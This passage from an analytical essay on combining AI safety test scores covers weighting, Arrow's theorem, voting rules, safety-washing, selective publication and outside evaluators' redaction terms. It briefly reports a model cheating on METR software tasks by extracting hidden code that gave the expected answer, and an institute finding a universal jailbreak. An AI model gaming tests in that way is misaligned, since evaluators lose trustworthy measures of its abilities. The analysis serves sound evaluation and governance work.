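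Software that grades AI answers one at a time, with no information about which system wrote them, is less prone to this kind of bias. The risk is greater when one team writes an overall assessment of its own model, as developers do in system cards. Testers who use human graders could give each grader one hazard category and a mix of answers from all the systems.

### Should everyone use the same rating?

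Forcing the agencies to use the same topics and weights would make their ratings agree more. The 2020 draft tested this with a standard list of topics, and the correlations rose. But *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023), by the same three researchers and a co-author, argues against requiring it. The paper argues that a mandatory rating would lock in an imperfect measure, that companies would learn to manipulate it, and that agencies would have little reason to look for a better one. It also argues that no single set of weights could be right, because some investors care most about the climate and others about discrimination or poverty.

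They want regulators to standardise the information that companies disclose, and to make agencies explain how they measure and combine it. They also propose a shared list of categories so that investors can compare agencies or switch between them. Agencies would still disagree, but more about opinions and less about facts.

Much of this seems to hold for AI tests too. Standard disclosure would mean publishing item-level records and failure rates in a common format, so that each party could regrade and reweight the results. A single official safety score would have the drawbacks they describe, and developers can tune a model to a fixed test much faster than a mining company can change its mines.

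The part of their argument that relies on competition is harder to apply to AI safety tests. According to the 2020 draft, investors pay for ESG ratings, so companies can't choose the agency that rates them most favorably. AI developers often run safety tests on their own models and choose which results to publish. If tests compete, developers could therefore favor the most lenient one. Requiring every developer to report results from a common minimum set of tests would limit this without imposing common weights.

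How much weights matter depends on what the parties already share. Weights explained only about 6% of the disagreement among the six rating agencies, which mostly gathered and scored their own information. In the study of 313 patients, everyone accepted the same answers to the same questionnaire, so the value sets accounted for the whole difference between 0.622 and 0.818. Two AI safety institutes that write their own prompts and use their own graders are in much the same position as the rating agencies, and new weights may do little to bring their results together. But if the institutes shared prompts, answers and grades, any remaining disagreement would come from the weights, so tools for changing them could still be useful.

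Testers could measure the split for AI directly. They would need two tests of the same systems, a mapping between the tests' categories, and the stored answers from both, so that each test's grader could mark the other test's answers. With only the published scores, they could estimate the weights but could not tell whether a difference came from the graders or the prompts.

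## Can different weightings be combined into one ranking?

Parties that accept the same prompts, answers and grades can still rank the systems differently because they choose different weights. Usually each party can act on its own ranking. But three public bodies that share a contract for one chatbot have to agree on which to choose, and a consumer magazine that prints a league table needs a single ranking.

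### One party or several

A counterterrorism agency that uses the 80/10/10 weighting can combine each system's three failure rates into one score. This requires only comparable scales, which failure rates provide, and nobody else has to agree with the agency's weights. The scores always produce a complete ranking, though some systems may tie.

Suppose the agency shares the contract with a consumer group that weights the categories equally and an anti-racism charity that uses 10/80/10.

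| Party | Weighting (weapons / hate / self-harm) | Ranking, safest first |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer group | Equal thirds | B, then A and D tied, then C |
| Agency | 80 / 10 / 10 | A, B, D, C |
| Charity | 10 / 80 / 10 | C, B, D, A |

Each party has a different favourite, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie, but comparing the systems two at a time produces a winner. The consumer group and the charity prefer B to A, the consumer group and the agency prefer B to C, and all three prefer B to D. B therefore beats every other system by majority. Economists call such an option a Condorcet winner, after the 18th-century French thinker who studied this way of voting.

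The parties could also average their scores, which has the same effect as averaging their weights. B again comes first, with 3.6, followed by C (4.7), D (4.8) and A (5.0). A beats C by majority but comes last here because the charity gives it a very bad score of 7.8. Averaging takes account of how strongly each party feels, so a party can gain by exaggerating. If the agency pretended to care only about weapons help, A's average would fall to 4.6, moving it from last place to second. The majority results would stay the same, because the agency would rank the systems in the same order.

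### What Arrow proved

Majority voting and averaging each have a weakness, so it is natural to look for a rule that has none. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such rule exists if it has to work from rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which read as follows when the voters are parties and the options are AI systems:

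- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always an order from best to worst, perhaps with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every party ranks one system above another, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no party gets its way on every pair of systems regardless of what the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two systems depends only on how the parties rank those two.

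Arrow's theorem states that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are three or more systems. A simple majority vote meets them all when several parties rank only two systems.

The last condition is the least intuitive. Suppose the parties use the Borda count, which gives a system 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last, and splits the points when systems tie. A gets 4.5 points and D gets 3.5. If B is withdrawn and the parties score the remaining three systems with 2, 1 and 0 points, A and D tie at 3.5, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and D. A was ahead only because the agency ranked it above B, while no party ranked D above B.

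Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the agency's own weighted sum, because the sum uses the sizes of the differences between failure rates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) call tests that combine scores "cardinal" and tests that combine rankings "ordinal", and they apply the theorem only to ordinal tests. A system's weighted sum depends only on its own failure rates, so adding another system can't change the order of two others unless the agency rescales the rates by the best and worst results.

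Averaging the parties' scores escapes Arrow's theorem in the same way, but it requires a stronger assumption. Arrow restricted his theorem to rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. A similar objection applies here. The agency can decide how many hate failures equal one weapons failure, but there is no obvious way to decide whether a point on its combined score matters as much as a point on the charity's. Making each party's weights add to 1 gives them all an equal say, which seems fair, but it doesn't measure how serious they think the failures are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen instead took the theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for good social decisions.

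### When majorities go in circles

Majority voting fails Arrow's second condition. Scoring the example systems with three other weightings shows this. The table gives the combined scores (lower is better).

| Weighting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Two of the three parties prefer A to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to A. B still beats all of them, so the parties can choose a system. But if B left the market, a majority would prefer some other system to whichever one they chose.

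*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in results for real language models. It used the results of models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and treated each measure of performance as a voter. These are three models' results in formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
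| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore beats one of the others on two of the three measures and loses to the other on two.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are less common than this suggests, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six measures. In a second analysis, the researchers checked every combination of 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of measures in every subject. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same size. The rate for majority voting fell to 80.84% when one measure of accuracy was combined with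 both time and length.

Averaging the models' ranks avoids cycles, but adding a new model can change the order of the others. The researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject this way and then added one more. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found an addition that reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. In world history, for example, they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude dropped from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed.

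### Preferences that fit on a line

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. In practice some combinations may never occur, and then a rule can sometimes meet the other four conditions.

The best-known case is single-peakedness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with three bears choosing porridge. The options lie on a line from cold to warm to hot. Mama bear wants her porridge as cold as possible, Papa bear wants it as hot as possible, and Baby bear likes warm best and hot second. Each bear has a favourite point on the line and likes the options less as they get further from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have preferences like this along the same line, majority voting always produces a ranking. The top option is the middle voter's favourite, which here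 is Baby bear's warm porridge.

Systems A, B and C fit on such a line, with B in the middle. A beats B only if weapons help has more than twice the weight of hate, and C beats B only if hate has more than twice the weight of weapons help. These conditions can't both hold, so no weighting puts B last. With three options, this makes the preferences single-peaked. So, ties aside, an odd number of parties could choose any weights without creating a cycle among A, B and C.

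With D added, the rankings are no longer single-peaked. The agency ranks C last and the charity ranks A last, so those two systems have to be at the ends of the line. The agency's ranking then requires B to be next to A, and the charity's requires B to be next to C, which is impossible because D must also go between A and C. Majority voting on the original three weightings still gives a consistent order (B, then A and D tied, then C). So single-peakedness guarantees a consistent order but isn't necessary for one.

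Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them (41%) the rankings were single-peaked in every subject. This condition held in 411 of the 415 combinations that used only accuracy measures, but those measures were slightly different ways of checking the same answers, so their rankings had little room to differ. It held in 1,015 of the 3,071 combinations (33%) that also included time or length.

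Parties that disagree about safety may do better than this, because they all start from the same failure rates. The rates alone rule out some rankings, as they do for A, B and C. Once testers have the parties' weights, they can check for a cycle with only a few comparisons.

### The choice of voting rule

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules for combining test results. With the original three weightings, seven rank B first and the eighth gives a three-way tie, but the rules differ on the rest of the order. The table shows five of the rules, with the average score for comparison.

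| Rule | What it counts | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | A, B and C tied, then D |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1 or 0 points by position | B, A, D, C |
| Dowdall | 1, 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 of a point by position | B, A, C, D |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten by majority, minus rivals lost to | B, then A and D tied, then C |
| Minimax | Votes against the system in its worst defeat | B, then A and C tied, then D |
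| Average score | The parties' combined scores | B, C, D, A |

Minimax and Dowdall put D last, Borda and Copeland put C last, and averaging puts A last. A magazine that used any of these rules could report that B was the parties' best compromise, but the rest of its ranking would depend on the rule it chose.

The rules based on rankings also ignore how close the scores are. The charity's score for C is only 0.2 points better than for B, well within sampling error, but plurality counts this as a full vote for C. The agency's 1.7-point preference for A over B also counts as one vote.

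Rofin and colleagues applied the rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks. On SuperGLUE, three of the five rules in the table ranked a different system first than the plain average did. The researchers also started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already ranked. This happened about nine times with Dowdall, eight with Borda, three with either Copeland or Minimax, and never with the average.

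A rule whose rankings change little when new models are added may have other weaknesses. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a test's 24 tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model first. The median model needed 22 tasks when the leaderboard ranked models by the share of comparisons they won, which gives the same order as Borda when there are no ties. It needed 13 with the average score and 12 with majority voting. So Borda was the hardest of the three to cheat in this way, although it is one of the rules whose rankings a new entrant can most easily change.

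No rule can make an overall ranking stable if models rank very differently from one category to another. Zhang and Hardt studied this in seven tests that average scores. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which brings all the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order. In an average, this has the same effect as reducing the task's weight. They searched for the changes that would most alter the overall ranking, allowing a task to lose at least 99% of its weight.

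On SuperGLUE, where the tasks tend to rank models similarly, the search reversed the order of 12% of pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, it reversed 54%, although the leaderboard's top 100 models may already have been close together. Across the tests, the correlation between disagreement among tasks and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. This figure probably includes artificial tests that the researchers added as extremes, such as one with random scores, so the correlation may be weaker for real tests alone. Zhang and Hardt found a weaker correlation (0.61) in eleven tests that use win rates, where they added weaker models instead of changing the tasks.

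They describe this as a trade-off between diversity and stability. A test of nearly identical tasks gives a stable ranking but measures only one thing. For a safety test, diversity seems worth the loss of stability, since dropping every category whose ranking differed from the others would hide the differences readers care about. The loss may also be smaller than a long list of categories suggests, if a few underlying traits explain most of the variation in safety scores, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

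The studies of voting rules and leaderboards mainly concern capability and efficiency, so their percentages may not apply to safety tests. The rules' arithmetic still applies, because they use only scores or rankings, regardless of what the test measured.

### What parties can report without a common ranking

Parties can use a partial order, which may rank some pairs and leave others unranked, instead of forcing a complete one. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) compares methods of training AI models on both speed and performance. It ranks one method above another only if the first is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the other. If the criteria conflict, it leaves the two methods unranked.

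Applied to failure rates, this is the same as dominance, and the only example systems it can rank are B and D, with B ahead. The standard is strict because a dominant system must win or tie even for someone who puts all the weight on a single category.

The parties can often settle more pairs by considering only the weightings they actually hold. One system goes above another if no party ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. With all three parties, this rule again settles only one pair, B over D, because the agency and the charity want nearly opposite things. But if the charity left the contract, the consumer group and the agency would agree on five of the six pairs. Both would rank A and B as the top two, D third and C last, leaving only the choice between A and B unsettled.

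Parties can also agree on a range of weights. Athanassoglou (2013), in *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons*, treats every weighting in a range as a voter and defines the range as

w = (1 − ε)·w₀ + ε·v,

where w₀ is a starting weighting, v is any weighting at all, and ε is a number from 0 to 1 that says how far people may depart from the start. If w₀ is equal thirds and ε is 0.25, every category keeps at least 25% of the weight. B comes first under every weighting in that range. It would keep first place until ε reached 4/13, or about 0.31, at which point someone who cared mostly about weapons help could prefer A.

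This result is more useful than a ranking under equal weights because readers can tell whether it applies to them. Anyone who gives each category at least a quarter of the weight can choose B without working out their exact priorities. The result doesn't cover the agency, which gives hate and self-harm 10% each.

### When people need one answer

An obvious objection to partial orders is that people must still choose between options the order leaves unranked. Rodemann and Blocher, for example, contributed equally to their paper but had to put one name first, and they report in a footnote that they tossed a coin to decide.

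A buyer acting alone doesn't need a combined ranking, because its own weights already give it a complete one. A regulator that decides which systems a company may sell doesn't need a ranking either. It has to approve or reject each system, and knowing that one system is safer than another doesn't show whether either is safe enough.

The complaint is much stronger when several parties have to buy one system together. But they need only a winner, which is easier to find than a full order. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking first for a system that beats every other by majority vote. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, and choose among them based on the priorities of the job. They tried this on 80 datasets that compare older machine-learning methods by accuracy and computing time. Majority voting gave a full order for 40 datasets,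 a single winner for another 21, and a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19.

A winner can also be more reliable than the order below it. Across repeated resamplings of the MMLU questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

A magazine that wants a full league table has to pick a rule for combining the rankings, and it should do so before it sees the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that working from rankings is easier to justify for a vote than for a judgement about what is best for society. The magazine can therefore fairly report that "these three bodies chose B", but calling B the safest system is a much bigger claim, because it depends on how bad each harm is, which the parties never agreed on.

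The vote also depends on who takes part. If two more agencies joined the contract and used the 80/10/10 weighting, A would beat B by three votes to two, with no change in the failure rates or in the original agencies' priorities. A joint ranking should therefore list the parties behind it and the weights each one used.

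## How can freedom over definitions make a system look safer than it is?

Developers can choose a definition of safety that favors their system, using the same freedom that lets readers weight results by their own priorities to find the system that suits them. Developers can do this at every step of a test without reporting any false numbers. Few cases are documented, and the best examples come from tests of capability or user preference. Most of these examples don't show that anyone meant to mislead.

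### Leaving out a harm

A developer can improve an average by dropping the category that worsens it most. If C's developer left self-harm out of the test, C's equally weighted average would fall from 5.33 to 4.0, and C would move from last place to second. The closest real example is the Russian guard model from Oblakov and colleagues. It seems to have done worst on the one topic they didn't name, but nothing shows that they omitted that topic's results for this reason.

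A developer can also keep the category but measure it with a test that any more capable model would pass. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use that word to mean presenting general progress in capability as progress in safety. To see which tests allow this, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. That sum captured 71% of the variation between the models, so they used it as a capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

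| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −0.50 |
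| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, report better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and call it safer. More capable models did worse on the two tests with negative correlations, so the developer would have a reason to leave those tests out.

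Ren and colleagues give a real example involving BBQ, a test that asks questions about people from different social groups. One version leaves out the information needed to answer, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. A second version supplies the information and mostly tests reading. Scores on the second version have a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the first. BBQ included the second version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure.

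The choice of formula can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, always with 60% confidence, while another answers 90% correctly, always with 95% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second is overconfident by 5 percentage points. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model gets the better score despite its worse calibration, because it answers more questions correctly. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

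A safety test can be useful even if its scores rise with capability. A chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for people who ask it about medicine, even if it improved only because it got bigger. Ren and colleagues wanted to identify research that makes models safer than growth alone would. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care whether an improvement came from research or growth, but they do need to know what improved. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues later found that truthfulness and strict refusal are separate traits, so a safety score based mostly on truthfulness tests could rise while a model remained just as willing to help with weapons.

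### Choosing a lenient grader

System A overtakes system B if the grader passes all of A's borderline answers on hate, so A's developer could try several graders and report the score from the most lenient one. There is no well-documented case of a developer doing this with a safety test.

A capability test shows how much the choice of definition can matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

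| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. Here the strictest grading gives the most reassuring figure, because a model with a short horizon seems less able to do dangerous work on its own. A developer who wants a model to look safe may therefore prefer strict grading for capability and lenient grading for behaviour.

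### Splitting and merging categories

Redrawing the categories lets a developer change the weights without mentioning them. Suppose C's developer splits hate into racism, sexism and religious hatred, and each system's failure rate in all three is the same as its rate for hate overall. With five equally weighted categories, C's average is (6 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 8) / 5 = 4.0. The developer could also merge weapons help and self-harm into one category called "physical harm".

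| System | Original three categories | Hate split into three | Weapons help and self-harm merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| B | 3.67 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| C | 5.33 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.75 |

Both changes move C from last to second and A from joint second to last. Splitting hate is equivalent to weighting the three categories 20/60/20, and merging the other two is equivalent to 25/50/25. A reader who saw only "equal weights" would have no reason to suspect either change.

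Averaging over prompts would stop the split from changing anything if the developer only relabelled the existing prompts. But if the developer wrote 1,000 prompts for each new category, hate would again get 60% of the weight.

Developers redraw categories, as Anthropic did when it separated disordered eating from self-harm, but they can have good reasons. No public evidence shows that a developer has redrawn a category to improve a safety ranking.

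### Picking weights after seeing the results

Once C's developer has the failure rates, it can search for weights that put C first, using the method that Kasparian and Rolland applied to the Better Life Index. C does best with 100% of the weight on hate, where it beats B by 2% to 3%. No case of this is well documented in AI safety testing, perhaps because developers seldom publish a weighted score.

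A system's winning share shows how unusual the weights have to be for it to win. With three categories, every weighting is a point in a triangle. Each corner puts all the weight on one category, and the midpoint of each side splits the weight equally between two. The winning share is the fraction of the triangle's area where the system has the lowest score.

D never wins, because B dominates it. A beats B when

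w1 + 9·w2 + 5·w3 < 4·w1 + 3·w2 + 4·w3, or 3·w1 > 6·w2 + w3.

The boundary is a straight line that cuts off the weapons corner. On the side between weapons help and hate, w3 is zero, so the line crosses where w1 is 2/3 and w2 is 1/3, one third of the way from the weapons corner. On the side between weapons help and self-harm, it crosses where w1 is 1/4, three quarters of the way from that corner. The triangle it cuts off has 1/3 of one side and 3/4 of the other, so its area is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 of the whole triangle.

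C beats B when w2 > 2·w1 + 4·w3. The boundary cuts off the hate corner 1/3 of the way towards weapons help and 1/5 of the way towards self-harm, so C's area is 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. The areas for A and C don't overlap, since A wins only with more than twice as much weight on weapons help as on hate, and C only with the reverse. B wins everywhere else, except for ties on the boundaries, which have no area.

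| System | Winning share | Largest possible lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 (25%) | 3.0 |
| B | 41/60 (68%) | 1.8 |
| C | 1/15 (7%) | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | – |

If C's developer advertised first place, readers could see from a published winning share of 7% that few weightings support the claim. A's largest winning margin is bigger than B's, but A wins much less often.

These shares treat every weighting as equally likely. But if most buyers were schools worried about self-harm, B would win nearly all of their comparisons, and A would if they were all counterterrorism agencies.

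### Choosing weak rivals

D loses to B under any weights, so D's developer could leave B out of the comparison. Without B, D comes first with 5.0, ahead of C (5.2) and A (5.8), when weapons help is weighted at 20% and each of the others at 40%. D's winning share rises from zero to 4/27, or about 15%.

Developers often choose which models to compare theirs with. Google, for instance, compared Gemini 3 Pro with its own previous model, which makes sense for existing customers but doesn't show whether a competitor is safer. There is no clear evidence that any developer has deliberately chosen weak rivals for a safety test.

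### Publishing only the good runs

The best-documented abuse comes at the last step, when developers choose which results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a voting site later renamed LMArena, had an undisclosed policy that let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers.

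Chatbot Arena turned the votes into scores with a statistical model that assumes unbiased sampling. Choosing the best of several scores breaks that assumption, because the highest score is partly due to luck. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a lead that size predicts winning about 64% of votes, even if the two models are actually equal. The researchers also submitted several private versions to the real site and found that a developer could get a higher score this way even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

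*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the site also showed proprietary models to voters more often and removed fewer of them. The developers of those models therefore collected more data on what voters liked.

This evidence concerns which answers people prefer, and no comparable study of safety tests seems to exist. The same arithmetic would apply to them, though. A and D tie at 5.0 with equal weights. Suppose A's developer runs the test ten times with 1,000 fresh prompts in each category and publishes the best result. A's average has a standard error of about 0.39 points, and the best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard errors below the true value. A's published score would then be about 4.4, making it appear safer than D. A would still appear less safe than B, so publishing the best of several runs matters most when systems have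 similar scores.

### Safeguards and their gaps

Each of these abuses has at least a partial remedy, but every remedy leaves something open.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and date the weights before testing | Searching for flattering weights | A developer who already knows how an earlier version scored |
| Always publish the full score profile | Dropping a bad category, or hiding it in an average | Harms nobody tested, and lenient grading |
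| Set a default weighting | A different "overall" score in every advertisement | A default, or a set of categories, that favours one system |
| Publish winning shares | Presenting an unusual weighting as typical | Splitting categories, or leaving out a strong rival |
| Give outsiders custody of the results | Publishing only the good runs | Private practice on similar prompts, and restrictions on what the outsiders may publish |

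Fixing weights in advance helps least when developers set them for their own systems. If earlier versions of A were already good at refusing weapons requests, A's developer could register 80/10/10 months ahead, and the early date would make a self-serving choice look impartial. The safeguard works much better when a buyer or a regulator sets the weights.

A default weighting can be useful even if it isn't the right one. If every developer had to report an equal-weight score alongside any other, A's "security-first" score of 2.2 would appear next to its equal-weight score of 5.0, and readers would at least see that the choice of weights matters.

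Winning shares are easy to manipulate. If C's developer splits the hate category into three and calculates the shares over all weightings of the resulting five categories, hate gets 60% of the weight on average instead of a third. C's share then rises from 7% to about 27%, and A's falls from 25% to about 3%. Testers should therefore publish winning shares for a list of categories fixed in advance, and recalculate the shares whenever they add a system.

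Outside custody is the only one of the five that deals directly with selective publication. The outsider keeps a record of every run, so a developer can't quietly discard the bad ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes existing arrangements. MLCommons runs AILuminate privately and keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the test. In Google DeepMind's trial of secure testing, Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. But even when an outsider holds the prompts, the public may see only the good results if a developer can take the test in private and then withhold its grade from publication, as MLCommons' opt-out may allow.

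### Who decides what outsiders can publish?

Outside evaluators can correct a selective account only if they can get the relevant evidence and report it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and didn't change any of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

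Sometimes evaluators can't properly test the final version of a system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's word that the fix worked.

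Both leading laboratories announced broader arrangements in late 2026. Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Under the publication terms quoted in Syzov's (2026) Ukrainian article on the announcement, Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents.

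OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What the developer can redact | Other limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
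| METR, at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | METR can't reveal what Anthropic redacted |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

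The rule about internal models leaves a gap similar to the one at Chatbot Arena. If OpenAI tested several internal models and released the one with the best results, Transluce could publish findings only on that one. Releasing the safest model is sensible, but its published score would be partly luck, and outsiders wouldn't know how many other models were tested. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's staff will see them.

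Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a jailbreak, since publishing it early would help attackers. But without a deadline, the company could release and advertise a model while a bad result stays unpublished.

Critics object mostly to the limits on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company hasn't already approved, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the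 arrangement over time. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

### What redaction did to one report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms can work. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. But heavy redaction can be avoided. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

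The episode also shows the value of outside access. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

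Anthropic's sentence was compatible with its estimate, but readers learned how close the figure was to two only because METR had seen the private report and could write about it. They still can't check METR's reasoning. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help competitors, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

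Byrne's distinction seems right. It also matters for people who define safety differently, because METR's conclusions reflect its view of which risks count. Someone who worries about other risks would need the evidence to reach their own conclusions. The right to disclose a redaction means they can learn that something is missing, but they still can't regrade or reweight it.

### A fixed definition also has winners

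If so many choices make abuse easy, testers could allow only one list of categories, one grader and one set of weights. Developers could then no longer choose the definitions that make their systems look safest. They could still publish selectively or tune their systems to the fixed test, but readers would at least know that every score measured the same thing.

A fixed definition also favours someone, but less visibly. If the official test uses the original three categories with equal weights, B's developer can advertise its system as the safest and A's can't, although A is much better for a counterterrorism agency. If the official test divides hate into three categories, C comes second instead of last. C benefits even if the people who drew up the categories didn't intend to help it. Once the weighting is official, most readers will stop noticing that it is a choice, and developers will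 have a strong reason to lobby the committee that sets it.

This reply is persuasive about weights, but it doesn't justify letting developers define safety for their own products. A fixed definition may happen to favor one system, but a developer who chooses the definition after seeing the results can make sure it favors theirs. It makes sense to let readers change the weights but require developers to report the same categories, with the default score beside any score of their own. A's developer could still argue that weapons matter most, but would also have to report the 9% for hate.

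## Do detailed scores make a test easier to overfit?

Requiring developers to report every category makes bad results harder to hide, but it also tells developers more about the test. A developer who sees how each version of a system scored can keep the changes that helped on the test's prompts, even if they make no difference on others. The published failure rates are then too low, even though nobody has lied, seen a hidden prompt or picked a flattering weighting. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because developers adapt each version to the results of earlier ones.

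### How a hidden test wears out

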